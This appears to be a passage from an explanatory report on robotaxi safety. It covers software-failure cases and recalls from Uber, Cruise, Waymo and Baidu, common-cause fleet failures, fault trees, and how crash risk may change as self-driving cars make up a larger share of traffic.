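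Familiarity should affect the two main risks in opposite ways. Drivers who have often seen a robotaxi wait at a stop sign will be less surprised by it, but they will also know how reliably it gives way. In the Dutch test, drivers who slowed down behind the "self-driving" car before overtaking it pulled back in closer to it with each encounter. Drivers who overtook without slowing down showed no such trend. Soni and colleagues attribute the trend to adaptation to the car, but it could instead come from practice at an unfamiliar task, like the closer stopping in the Delft simulator.

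None of these experiments followed people for months. The nearest substitute is Waymo's crash record, which shows a reduction in injury crashes that has held steady as the cars have driven more miles. If people in its cities had been taking steadily greater risks around its cars, that reduction should have shrunk. But Waymo has also updated its software many times and moved into new cities where drivers had never met a self-driving car, and either change could have hidden the effect.

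## What new risks does software failure bring?

Self-driving software has contributed to one death and at least one serious injury. Far more often, it has made cars break traffic rules, enter dangerous places or block streets without hitting anyone. Every car in a fleet also runs much the same software, so one fault can affect all of them, a risk that human drivers don't bring.

In a broad sense, software fails whenever the automated system drives wrongly or stops driving, even if every part of the car is working. Most of the public evidence comes from recalls. A company that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, which can also open its own investigation. Because the company owns its robotaxis, it handles a recall by sending them new software or stopping them from using certain roads, without a garage visit.

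| Type of failure | Example | Collision? |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassifies an object | Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Yes, a pedestrian died |
| Predicts another road user wrongly | Waymo and a towed pickup, Phoenix, 2023 | Yes, two, no injuries |
| Detects the hazard, chooses an unsafe maneuver | Waymo on a flooded road, 2026 | None reported |
| Leaves its operational design domain unnoticed | Waymo in closed freeway lanes, 2026 | None reported in the fall events |
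| Stops in a live lane | Waymo in a San Francisco power cut, 2025 | No, blocked traffic |
| Loses its network link | Baidu, Wuhan, 2026 | Reportedly several, no injuries |
| Receives a faulty update | Waymo and school buses, 2025 | No |
| Comes under attack | Researchers and a Jeep, 2015 | No, a demonstration |

Real cases often combine several types.

### Failures that led to crashes

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched between them several times. With each change, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not recognize her steady movement into the car's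 path. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The Uber test car was traveling at about 43 mph and was more than 100 meters from the pedestrian when it first detected her. Hard braking would have stopped it in less than 30 meters. The system did not recognize the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited another second before slowing, because Uber had built in a delay to prevent braking for false alarms. The test driver was looking at her phone. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

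In December 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backward and at an angle, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. The software had mispredicted the pickup's path because the pickup was pointing one way and moving another. Waymo recalled 444 cars. The damage was minor, but the second crash shows that two cars with the same software can make the same mistake in the same place.

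In October 2023, a Cruise car braked but still hit a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, which is a sensible response to many minor crashes, but the pedestrian was still underneath and the car dragged her. Teoh and colleagues judge that the dragging probably injured her further, and that this crash and Uber's were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both programs. Cruise recalled 950 cars so that they would remain stopped after such a collision.

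One of Waymo's two November 2026 recalls also followed a collision. A Waymo was obeying a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver who loses sight of an officer usually assumes the last instruction still applies. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, before filing the recall.

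In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the child ran out from behind a parked SUV and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before contact. It is unclear whether the software failed, and NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating. A fast reaction wouldn't rule out a software failure, since a careful driver might already have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time.

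### Dangerous driving without a collision

The clearest example of a faulty update involves school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. From September 2025, some Waymos stopped as required but then set off again while children could still have been crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, explains why in unusual detail.

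Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep its cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting at a school bus was holding the bus up, and drove the car on to clear the way. The feature had not caused this problem before the release. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and recalled 3,067 cars.

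The flood recall involves a car that detected a hazard but responded badly to it. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo reached deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars that might do the same on faster roads. On the day of the incident, Waymo temporarily narrowed its cars' operational design domain to exclude places and weather where such floods were likely. A month later, the company suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026).

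Closed freeway lanes have been harder to handle. In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, five of them on a single day. On May 18, seven entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. A passenger in one of those cars told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

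Waymo paused freeway driving and sent out new software between June 16 and June 29. The update was meant to help cars recognize construction zones better, give those zones more weight relative to other hazards and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. Its cars began returning to freeways on June 25.

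The problem returned in the fall, when three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways until the company demonstrates a fix. The department called them an "imminent hazard" to public safety because they had repeatedly entered zones where people and equipment were at work (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

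Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in every state and filed the second November recall, which concerned closed lanes. Rivers reports that this recall lists eight incidents from October 1 to November 6 and three more on November 9. At the end of November, the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

None of those 11 incidents caused a collision, but that is weak evidence that such incidents are safe. Even if one in five entries into a closed lane ended in a collision, there would be about a 9% chance that none of the 11 would.

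### Cars that stop in the road

When a Level 4 car meets a situation it can't handle, its software performs a minimal risk maneuver, which usually means pulling over or stopping. Stopping can shift the danger to whoever is behind the car.

A large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymos stopped in the streets. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day by treating them as four-way stops, which is the right rule for a dark signal. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and a backlog built up because too few staff were available to answer so many requests at once.

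Cruise had similar trouble in August 2023, when about ten of its cars blocked streets in the city's North Beach district. The company blamed an overloaded mobile network during a music festival.

The largest known stoppage happened in Wuhan on the evening of March 31, 2026. Between 80 and 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on ring roads and other main routes, according to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. (The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu puts the number at 100 or more.) The article describes several crashes in which drivers couldn't avoid the stopped cars and rear-ended them, and a passenger who was stranded on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Police said nobody was hurt.

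The same article attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered an automatic stop. That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Police gave only a preliminary finding of system failure, and Baidu had still not published a cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). One passenger quoted there said customer service had blamed the network.

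China suspended robotaxi authorizations for several months afterward, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). Apollo Go returned to outlying districts of Wuhan in August. A draft national standard, finished in June, would require cars to respond sensibly using their onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

The Wuhan failures and the Cruise crash show why no single emergency response is safe everywhere. The Cruise car should have stayed where it was instead of pulling over, whereas the cars in Wuhan stayed where they were on fast roads and should have pulled over or driven on to somewhere safer. To choose the right response, a car has to assess its surroundings just when something has gone wrong with the system it uses to assess them.

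Crash statistics leave out most stoppages. Tsipursky (2026) notes in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* that a crash rate doesn't count blocked bike lanes or obstructed emergency crews, and that NHTSA warned in July 2026 of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. If a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death won't appear in crash records.

An attacker could also cause a stoppage or a crash. In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over its mobile connection while a journalist was driving it on a highway. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The Jeep was a human-driven car, but robotaxis also depend on a mobile connection, and an attacker who gained control of a company's software update system could reach its whole fleet. Protesters in San Francisco used a cruder method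 in 2023, when they disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

### One fault in many cars

A common-cause failure is one fault that makes many vehicles fail in the same way, often at the same time. A hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day, illustrates its effect.

Suppose first that the failures are independent, like flat tires. With N cars and a daily chance p, the mean number of failures is

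N × p = 3,000 × 0.001 = 3 a day,

and the variance is

N × p × (1 − p) ≈ 3.

Now suppose that the only possible failure is a shared fault, also with a chance of 1 in 1,000 each day, that stops every car. The mean is again 3, because 3,000 failures on one day in 1,000 average out to 3 a day. The variance is

N² × p × (1 − p) ≈ 9,000.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failures per day | 3 | 3 |
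| Variance | About 3 | About 9,000 |
| Standard deviation | 1.7 | 95 |
| Days with no failures | 5% | 99.9% |
| Typical worst day in ten years | About 11 failures | 3,000 failures |

The two fleets have the same average failure rate, but their failures would affect a city differently. Three stopped cars a day are a nuisance, while 3,000 at once could close main roads and delay ambulances. Remote help would also take longer. If the company has 75 people on duty and each needs two minutes to free a car, they can free three cars in two minutes but need 80 minutes to free 3,000.

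Real fleets lie between these extremes. Reliability engineers often describe the mixture with a beta factor, the share of failures that comes from a common cause. If the beta factor is only 1%, a fault that stops the whole fleet happens about once in 270 years, but the variance is about 93, or 31 times what it would be if all failures were independent.

Waymo's freeway incidents are too clustered to be independent. The 13 in the first recall fell on just three dates between April 11 and May 18, though they averaged about one every three days over that period. At that rate, the chance of seven or more independent incidents on any particular day is less than one in ten million. All the cars had the same software, but a shared fault can cause trouble in only a few of them because it appears only where its trigger does, such as a certain arrangement of cones. The school-bus fault, for example,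 was in 3,067 cars and led to 12 citations in about seven weeks.

Common causes also make a good safety record less reassuring. The fleet with the shared fault has a 69% chance of getting through a whole year without a single failure. At Waymo's recent pace, a fleet would drive about 200 million miles in that year. Those miles are good evidence about faults that strike cars one at a time, but for a fault that strikes all of them on the same day, the year provides only 365 trials. (Clustered failures also cause problems for the regression models that predict crashes, which assume that crashes at different sites are independent once the models have accounted for the sites' features.)

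### Fault trees

Before robotaxis had much of a driving record, researchers tried to calculate their failure rates from those of their parts. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, such as the car losing track of its surroundings, and traces the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. The event's probability is roughly the sum of the failures' probabilities if any one of them is enough to cause it, or the product if two independent failures must happen together.

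*Risk Analysis of Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic Streams* (Bhavsar, Das and colleagues, 2017) built fault trees for an automated vehicle and for the road around it, using component failure probabilities from published studies and public data. From its components alone, the vehicle had about a 14% probability of failure over its lifetime. With failures of the road infrastructure included, the total was 158 failures per million miles.

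These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. A failure in the tree is not a crash, and driverless Waymos have had only 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles from all causes. The inputs also describe components from a decade ago. More importantly, the tree mostly counts things that break. Waymo reported no broken part in its recalls over school buses, floods and closed lanes. In the school-bus filing, it said the sensors remained fully functional while the cars drove past the bus.

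Multiplying the probabilities in the tree also understates the risk when a single cause can disable several parts. Suppose a car has two sensors, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given trip, and needs only one of them. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail on one trip in a million. If 5% of each sensor's failures come from something that disables both, such as heavy rain or the same software bug, both fail on about one trip in 20,000, or about 50 times as often.

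### Does one fix repair the whole fleet?

Shared software also has a large advantage, because a company can correct a mistake in every car. Waymo decided on October 30, 2025 to send out the school-bus fix early, and had installed it in all 3,067 cars by November 17. It applied its flood restrictions on the day of the incident. Owners of ordinary recalled cars can take years to visit a dealer, and some never do. Human driving habits are even harder to correct, because what one driver learns from a near miss doesn't help other drivers.

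The advantage depends on the fix working. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, called a recall query, into whether Waymo's school-bus update had worked. The query covers 2,895 cars, and most of the reported violations happened after November 17, 2025, the date when Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and nearly a year passed between then and the query. Because the second period was so much longer, most of the violations that occurred could fall within it even if the update had prevented many more. To judge the update's effect, NHTSA needs to know how many school buses the cars met in each period.

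The violations that continued to endanger children at bus stops after the update may also have a different cause. Waymo's recall describes a car that stops for a bus and then sets off too early. In its earlier investigation, NHTSA asked about a wider range of behavior, including passing a bus that is only preparing to load or unload. A car that never stops commits the same offense because of a different fault, which the update might not have fixed.

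The freeway record is similarly ambiguous. Waymo listed 13 incidents before its June update and 11 in the fall, but without the number of freeway miles or closures in each period, nobody outside the company can tell whether the update helped. California's regulator concluded that the update wasn't enough.

Updates can also introduce faults, as the August 2025 release did. Companies reduce this risk by trying new software on part of the fleet first. The August release reached most of Waymo's cars only in mid-September, and the first violation Waymo later traced to it came after that, on September 22. A small trial could easily have missed the problem. At the rate police issued the 12 citations, 100 cars running the new software for four weeks would have received about 0.2 citations. The number of violations would be higher, since some go unticketed, but a staged release is still much better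 at catching common faults than rare ones.

Restricting where the cars can go doesn't fix the fault, but it is the most dependable quick remedy because engineers don't have to understand the fault first. Keeping Waymo's cars off freeways prevents collisions in closed freeway lanes, but the company still has to solve the problem before the cars return.

### Does removing human error remove most crashes?

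In an NHTSA survey of crashes between 2005 and 2007, investigators assigned the "critical reason" for the crash to a driver in about 94% of cases. The critical reason is the last failure in the chain of events that led to a crash, and NHTSA cautioned that it is not the same as the cause. If a driver misjudges a badly marked curve, for instance, investigators can record a driver error even though better markings would have prevented the crash. Advocates of self-driving cars nonetheless often say that human error causes 94% of crashes, and infer that automation could prevent nearly all of them.

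In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) of IIHS tested the inference. They sorted the driver errors in more than 5,000 crashes from the same survey into failures to perceive a hazard, wrong predictions, bad plans or decisions, poor control of the car, and incapacity, such as being drunk or asleep. They then imagined that every vehicle was self-driving, with perfect perception and no incapacity, but otherwise made the mistakes that people make.

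Self-driving cars would prevent only about a third of the crashes if all they eliminated were perception errors and incapacity. Perception errors alone accounted for 24% of the crashes and incapacity for 10%. Bad plans and decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions, played a part in about 40%. To prevent most crashes, the cars would have to make better decisions than people do as well as see better.

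The one-third figure describes self-driving cars that speed and tailgate as people do, and it was never meant as a forecast, though people sometimes quote it as one. Waymo's cars mostly don't speed or tailgate, and their police-reportable crash rate is about two thirds below the human rate, even though they share the road with human drivers who make every kind of error. Mueller and colleagues' reasoning has held up better than the number. They warned that better sensors would not prevent bad decisions about things the car had detected. Waymo's recalls for school buses and floods, and partly those for construction zones, concern this kind of error.

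The 94% argument also leaves out the crashes that software adds. If automation prevents a fraction r of human drivers' crashes and adds new ones equal to a fraction s of the human rate, then

new crash rate = human crash rate × (1 − r + s).

Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study was 0.32 times the human rate. If new kinds of failure added crashes equal to 5% of the human rate, the cars must have avoided 73% of the crashes that human drivers would have had. If they added none, the figure is 68%. Researchers can't tell which is right from the crash rate alone. They would have to judge whether a competent human driver would have avoided each crash. They would also have to estimate s, the rate added by new failures, from the faults that have appeared so far, and a rare fault shared by the whole fleet could be missing from years of data.

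## How might crash risk change as the share of self-driving cars grows?

If self-driving cars collide with human drivers less often than human drivers collide with one another, replacing human-driven cars with them should reduce crashes from the start. Waymo's record suggests that its cars do collide with human drivers less often. Simulations of larger shares give conflicting results, mostly because researchers assume different things about how the cars will drive. No city yet has enough self-driving cars for an effect to show in its crash totals.

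### Counting encounters

Let p be the share of self-driving cars in traffic. If vehicles mix at random, two that meet are both human-driven with probability (1 − p)², one of each kind with probability 2p(1 − p), and both self-driving with probability p². Set the risk of a crash in an encounter between two human drivers at 1, and call the risk m in a mixed encounter and a between two self-driving cars. The total risk, relative to traffic with only human drivers, is

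R = (1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p)m + p²a

At small shares, p² hardly matters, and each percentage point of self-driving cars changes the total by about 2(m − 1) percent. Crashes therefore increase at first only if m is above 1. The factor of two arises because the self-driving car can be either vehicle in the encounter. The table uses a = 0.2, which represents an assumption that self-driving cars are very safe with one another.

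| Share of self-driving cars | Total risk if m = 1.2 | Total risk if m = 0.5 | Total risk if m = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 1.03 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 75% | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With m at 1.2, the total peaks about 3% above its starting level when 17% of the cars are self-driving, and falls back to its starting level when a third are. Self-driving cars that human drivers found fairly confusing would therefore do limited harm overall, but the harm would come while the public was still forming an opinion of them.

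Today's crash records give a rough value for m. When self-driving cars are rare, nearly every vehicle they meet has a human driver, so m is approximately the self-driving fleet's rate of two-vehicle crashes divided by the human rate. IIHS put that ratio at 0.36 for Waymo. With that value, a 10% share of self-driving cars would reduce two-vehicle crashes by about 12%. People who never ride in a self-driving car would also benefit, because a human driver's rate of such crashes would fall to (1 − p) + pm, or 0.94, of the rate with no self-driving cars.

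The estimate applies to Waymo's cars on city streets. Another company's cars could have a much higher m, and the figure for a whole city would be an average weighted by how much each fleet drives. There is no comparable estimate of a, since two self-driving cars seldom meet, and cars with the same software might make the same mistake at the same moment. This uncertainty is unimportant at a 10% share but decisive at high ones. (Crashes involving only one vehicle don't depend on encounters, so they change in direct proportion to p.)

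### What the formula leaves out

A self-driving car can cause a crash without being hit. If it stops abruptly, the car behind it may stop in time but be hit by the next car. Police will record a collision between two human drivers, and m won't include it. To cancel the benefit of an m of 0.36, each Waymo would have to cause about 1.8 such collisions per million miles. That is nearly twice the rate at which Waymos are in two-vehicle crashes themselves, so these collisions probably reduce the benefit rather than reverse it.

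Traffic also isn't randomly mixed, because robotaxis gather in busy districts and around their depots. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, describe the order of cars in a lane with a clustering number, O. It is 0 for random order and approaches 1 as each kind of car increasingly follows its own kind. The proportion of mixed pairs becomes

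2p(1 − p)(1 − O)

and the pairs that this removes are split equally between the other two kinds. The same arithmetic works for encounters. With a 10% share and O at 0.5, half of the mixed encounters disappear. If m is 1.2, total risk drops from 1.03 to 0.97, so clustering removes the initial increase. If m is 0.36, total risk goes up slightly, from 0.88 to 0.90, because fewer human drivers meet the safer cars. Keeping self-driving cars in their own lanes would therefore be a sensible precaution with a fleet that human drivers handle badly, but would waste some of the benefit of a good one.

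Robotaxis also drive in more dangerous places and at more dangerous times than the average car. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a study on Waymo's website, estimates that human drivers who drove in the same places and at the same hours as the fleet would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the crash rate of human drivers overall. Compared with those drivers, the fleet still had 82% fewer injury crashes, so when it drives doesn't explain its advantage. Replacing human driving in these places should prevent more crashes per mile than the formula predicts. The gain per mile would then shrink as the cars spread to quieter suburbs.

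The largest omission may be extra traffic. The formula assumes every self-driving mile replaces a human-driven one, but robotaxis drive empty between trips, and some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. At small shares, two-vehicle crashes fall only if each self-driving mile replaces more than m human-driven miles (about 0.36 for Waymo). If half of a fleet's miles are empty and all its passengers would otherwise have driven the same distance, each robotaxi mile replaces half a human-driven mile, and crashes fall. If the fleet's miles are still half empty but only half of its passengers would have driven, each robotaxi mile replaces a quarter of a human-driven mile, and crashes increase.

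Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) quotes a San Francisco report that attributes about half of the city's increase in congestion between 2010 and 2016 to ride-hailing and predicts that robotaxis will add traffic in a similar way. David Zipper, a journalist who writes for Bloomberg, argues in the article that robotaxis could increase crashes overall even if each mile is safer. This is possible because the added miles could outweigh the lower risk per mile. Whether it happens depends on how passengers would otherwise have traveled, and Waymo gave Streetsblog no evidence that its service leads people to drive their own cars less.

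### Simulating larger shares

Researchers study shares that don't yet exist with traffic microsimulation, in which a computer moves every vehicle on a stretch of road forward in steps of about a tenth of a second. Each vehicle follows a car-following rule and a lane-changing rule. A common car-following rule is the Intelligent Driver Model, the one that the Delft researchers fitted to their drivers. It sets acceleration at

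A × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²]

where A is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the gap the driver wants. As the gap shrinks, the last term grows and the car brakes harder. The lane-changing rule decides whether the gap in the next lane is large enough.

The researchers give some vehicles different rules to represent automated cars, then repeat the simulation with different shares of them. Simulated cars seldom or never crash, so the researchers count conflicts, which are moments when two vehicles come close to colliding. They typically count a conflict when the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds.

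Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2020), in *Crash Severity and Rate Evaluation of Conventional Vehicles in Mixed Fleets*, simulated the Geelong Ring Road, an Australian motorway with two lanes in each direction, including its ramps, signals and roundabouts. They raised the share of automated cars in steps of 10% and ran each case three times. Conflicts per human-driven vehicle fell until the share reached 60%, then increased. The researchers suggest that human drivers may be unable to adapt to the automated cars' tightly synchronized driving, and conclude that the full benefit comes only when every car is automated.

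That conclusion depends on how they measured conflicts. They left out every conflict in which the automated car was behind, because the accepted thresholds were developed for human drivers. If every car were automated, the count would therefore be zero however the cars behaved. They also divided the count by the number of human-driven vehicles, which falls to a quarter of its earlier level as the automated share rises from 60% to 90%. Unless the rate at least quadrupled over that range, the total number of these conflicts kept falling.

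If the risk in each kind of encounter stayed constant, the rate per human-driven vehicle would follow a straight line as the share of self-driving cars grew. The rate instead changes direction at a 60% share, so either the encounters themselves became more dangerous, perhaps because traffic moved faster, or three runs were too few to give a smooth curve.

*Measuring Collision Risk in Mixed Traffic Flow* (2024) found that collision risk increased when 40 to 60% of cars were automated and fell at higher shares. The paper simulates morning traffic on 640 meters of US Route 101, a five-lane freeway in California. Automated cars in the simulation exchange data by radio to coordinate their braking, but an automated car that follows a human driver loses this link and has to rely on its own sensors.

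The formula for encounters explains most of this. With random mixing, automated cars that have lost their link make up p(1 − p) of all vehicles, which peaks at 25% when p is one half. The paper also reports that a straight line fits its risk index well across the full range of shares, so the bump in the index at middle shares can't be very large.

Two simulations of city intersections found that safety improved starting from the lowest shares they compared. In *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025), safety violations were 9.3% lower with a 20% share of connected automated cars than with none, and 13.0% lower with 40%. With the 40% share, violations averaged about 4,817 over 20 runs, with a spread of ±1,570. If that spread is the standard deviation between runs, the 13% reduction is only about twice the uncertainty in the average.

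Fan (2025), in *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 14 intersections and about 7,900 vehicles. The automated cars learned by trial and error when to stop and go at intersections without signals. In the baseline network, 6.9% of vehicles collided when 20% of vehicles were automated, and 2.8% collided when 80% were. Networks that let automated cars manage some of the intersections had lower collision rates at every share, although two of the five layouts had more collisions at 40% than at 20%. Fan didn't test traffic without automated cars, so the results don't show whether adding the first ones reduced collisions.

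The simulated collision rates are also far too high to be realistic. A human driver in the IIHS data would have to drive about 17,000 miles to have a 6.9% chance of being in a police-reported crash, but each of Fan's simulations lasted less than 17 minutes.

| Study | Automated cars | At low shares | At higher shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Connected, very small gaps | Conflicts per human-driven vehicle fall | Fall until 60%, then increase |
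| *Measuring Collision Risk in Mixed Traffic Flow* | Connected only behind one another | No marked change | Risk increases at 40–60%, then falls |
| *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* | Connected | Violations 9% lower at 20% | 13% lower at 40%, 11% at 60% |
| Fan | Learned when to enter intersections | No comparison with human drivers alone | Collisions mostly fall from 20% to 80% |

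*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) used real people instead of simulated human drivers. In a driving simulator, 63 people made 241 drives among four different shares of automated trucks. They had 113 rear-end conflicts with the vehicle ahead, and the rate hardly differed between the shares (p = 0.98). With only about 28 conflicts per share, the experiment could have missed a 50% increase from one share to another.

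### Following times, radio links and braking waves

Low shares matter most for the next decade. At those shares, most automated cars will be following human drivers, so simulation results depend heavily on how they follow. Sinha and colleagues had their automated cars keep a gap of half a meter, whereas Waymo's cars keep longer gaps than people do. Simulations with such different gaps can't be expected to give matching results, even at the same share of automated cars.

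Real following times also change with speed. Lyu and colleagues fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to about 10.6 million four-second recordings of one car following another. Automated cars left longer following times than human drivers at 10 meters per second (22 mph), but shorter ones at 20 and 30 meters per second. Part of this difference may come from the data, because many high-speed recordings of automated cars come from highways and one of the sources contains ordinary cars using adaptive cruise control.

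Radio links between vehicles are another source of disagreement. If both cars in a pair need the equipment and a share p of cars has it, p² of pairs benefit, which is 4% at a 20% share and 64% at an 80% share. *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (2026) finds this pattern for cars that warn one another about hidden road users. Under the conventional two-way scheme, safety improved substantially only at high shares. An asymmetric scheme improved safety more at a 25% share than the conventional one did at 75 to 90%. Simulations that assume such links are weak evidence about today's self-driving cars, which Lyu and colleagues describe as non-cooperative.

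The remaining assumption is about string stability, which is whether a change in speed shrinks or grows as it passes back through a line of cars. A slowdown fades if each driver brakes slightly less than the driver ahead, but if each brakes slightly more, it grows until cars far back have to stop, creating the queues that drivers run into.

If each car in a line changes speed by G times as much as the car ahead, the nth follower changes speed by Gⁿ times as much as the lead car. After 50 followers, the change is 2.7 times the original if G is 1.02, and about a third of the original if G is 0.98.

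In Lyu and colleagues' simulated lines of 100 cars traveling at 10 meters per second, a slow fluctuation at the front could grow to 3.5 times its original size by the time it reached the back. This is the 95th percentile of their runs for the worst mixture, and an average G of 1.013 would be enough to produce it. The worst mixtures had a high share of automated cars clustered together. At 20 meters per second, fluctuations grew to at most about 1.4 times their original size, and at 30 they barely grew. Human drivers also amplified slowdowns at low speed. The fluctuations took about a minute or longer, which leaves each driver plenty of time to react, so these results are better evidence about stop-and-go traffic than about emergency braking.

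Other researchers reach the opposite conclusion because they assume the automated cars are designed to smooth traffic. *A multi-class non-local macroscopic model with time delay* (2025) cites an estimate that automated cars can damp stop-and-go waves at a share of about 5% if they are evenly spaced, and at a higher share if they are not. Both findings can be true, because a few cars programmed to damp these waves could smooth traffic on a whole road, but most of the automated cars in Lyu and colleagues' recordings weren't programmed to do so.

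### Simulated drivers who can't crash

The main objection to these simulations is that their human drivers are too good. Engineers developed the Intelligent Driver Model and the older Wiedemann model to reproduce traffic flow, and simulated drivers in both brake in time by design. They don't look at a phone or misjudge a merging truck, so the simulations leave out the errors that automation is supposed to remove. The simulated human-driven and self-driving cars differ only in the gaps and reaction times that the researchers chose, so the results partly follow from the researchers' assumptions.

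A possible remedy is to learn the drivers' behavior from recordings. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) tested this at five intersections with traffic signals in Leeds, England. The study compared the Wiedemann model, with its default settings, to a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. Each model simulated an hour of morning traffic five times at every intersection. The researchers then used the simulated near-collisions to estimate the number of crashes per year, and compared the estimates with police records for 2021 to 2023.

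The Wiedemann model produced no crashes, and the crash predictions based on its conflicts were either zero or statistically invalid. The Intelligent Driver Model did no better. All five of the learned model's predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals for the real crash rates when the researchers analyzed each run separately and averaged the results, but only three did when they pooled the runs.

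This test is less demanding than it sounds because the police recorded only 17 crashes at the five intersections in three years, which makes the intervals wide. A prediction of 1.5 crashes a year at every intersection would also have fallen within all five intervals. Guessing one crash a year at every intersection would have given a smaller average error (0.53) than the separate runs (0.61) or the pooled runs (0.56). But the simulation had no local crash data on which to base such a guess. It predicted roughly the right number of crashes and correctly identified the most dangerous intersection using only the road layout, signals and traffic.

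The comparison is a little unfair to the older models. Earlier researchers got useful predictions from the Wiedemann model after adjusting it to recordings from the intersections they were studying. Liu and colleagues chose not to do this because planners can't record traffic at an intersection that hasn't been built.

The learned model's simulated crashes were useless for estimating real crash rates. It produced none at some intersections, but at the one with the most crashes it produced 27 in five simulated hours, equivalent to about 47,000 a year. The police recorded fewer than three a year there. Crashes are so rare in the training recordings that the model had little chance to learn how people cause them. It is also slow, taking about ten hours to simulate one hour of traffic.

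Liu and colleagues simulated only human drivers, so they answered only part of the objection. A forecast for mixed traffic also needs a realistic model of self-driving cars and of how people respond to them. *DRIFT* (2026) partly addresses this by generating traffic with a learned model that takes each vehicle's type and the overall share of self-driving cars as inputs. But no recordings exist of streets where half the cars are self-driving, so any learned model has to extrapolate to that share.

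### Have any city's crashes changed?

No controlled study seems to have tested whether a city's total crashes changed after robotaxis arrived. Streetsblog made a simple comparison over time for two cities. In San Francisco, traffic injuries rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths rose from 26 to 27. Streetsblog reported the increase in injuries as 2.6%, but it is 0.4%. In Phoenix, pedestrian deaths rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023.

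These figures don't show that robotaxis failed to help, because nobody knows what the totals would have been without them. Pedestrian deaths increased across the United States between 2019 and 2023, and Waymo's fleet in Phoenix was small for most of that time.

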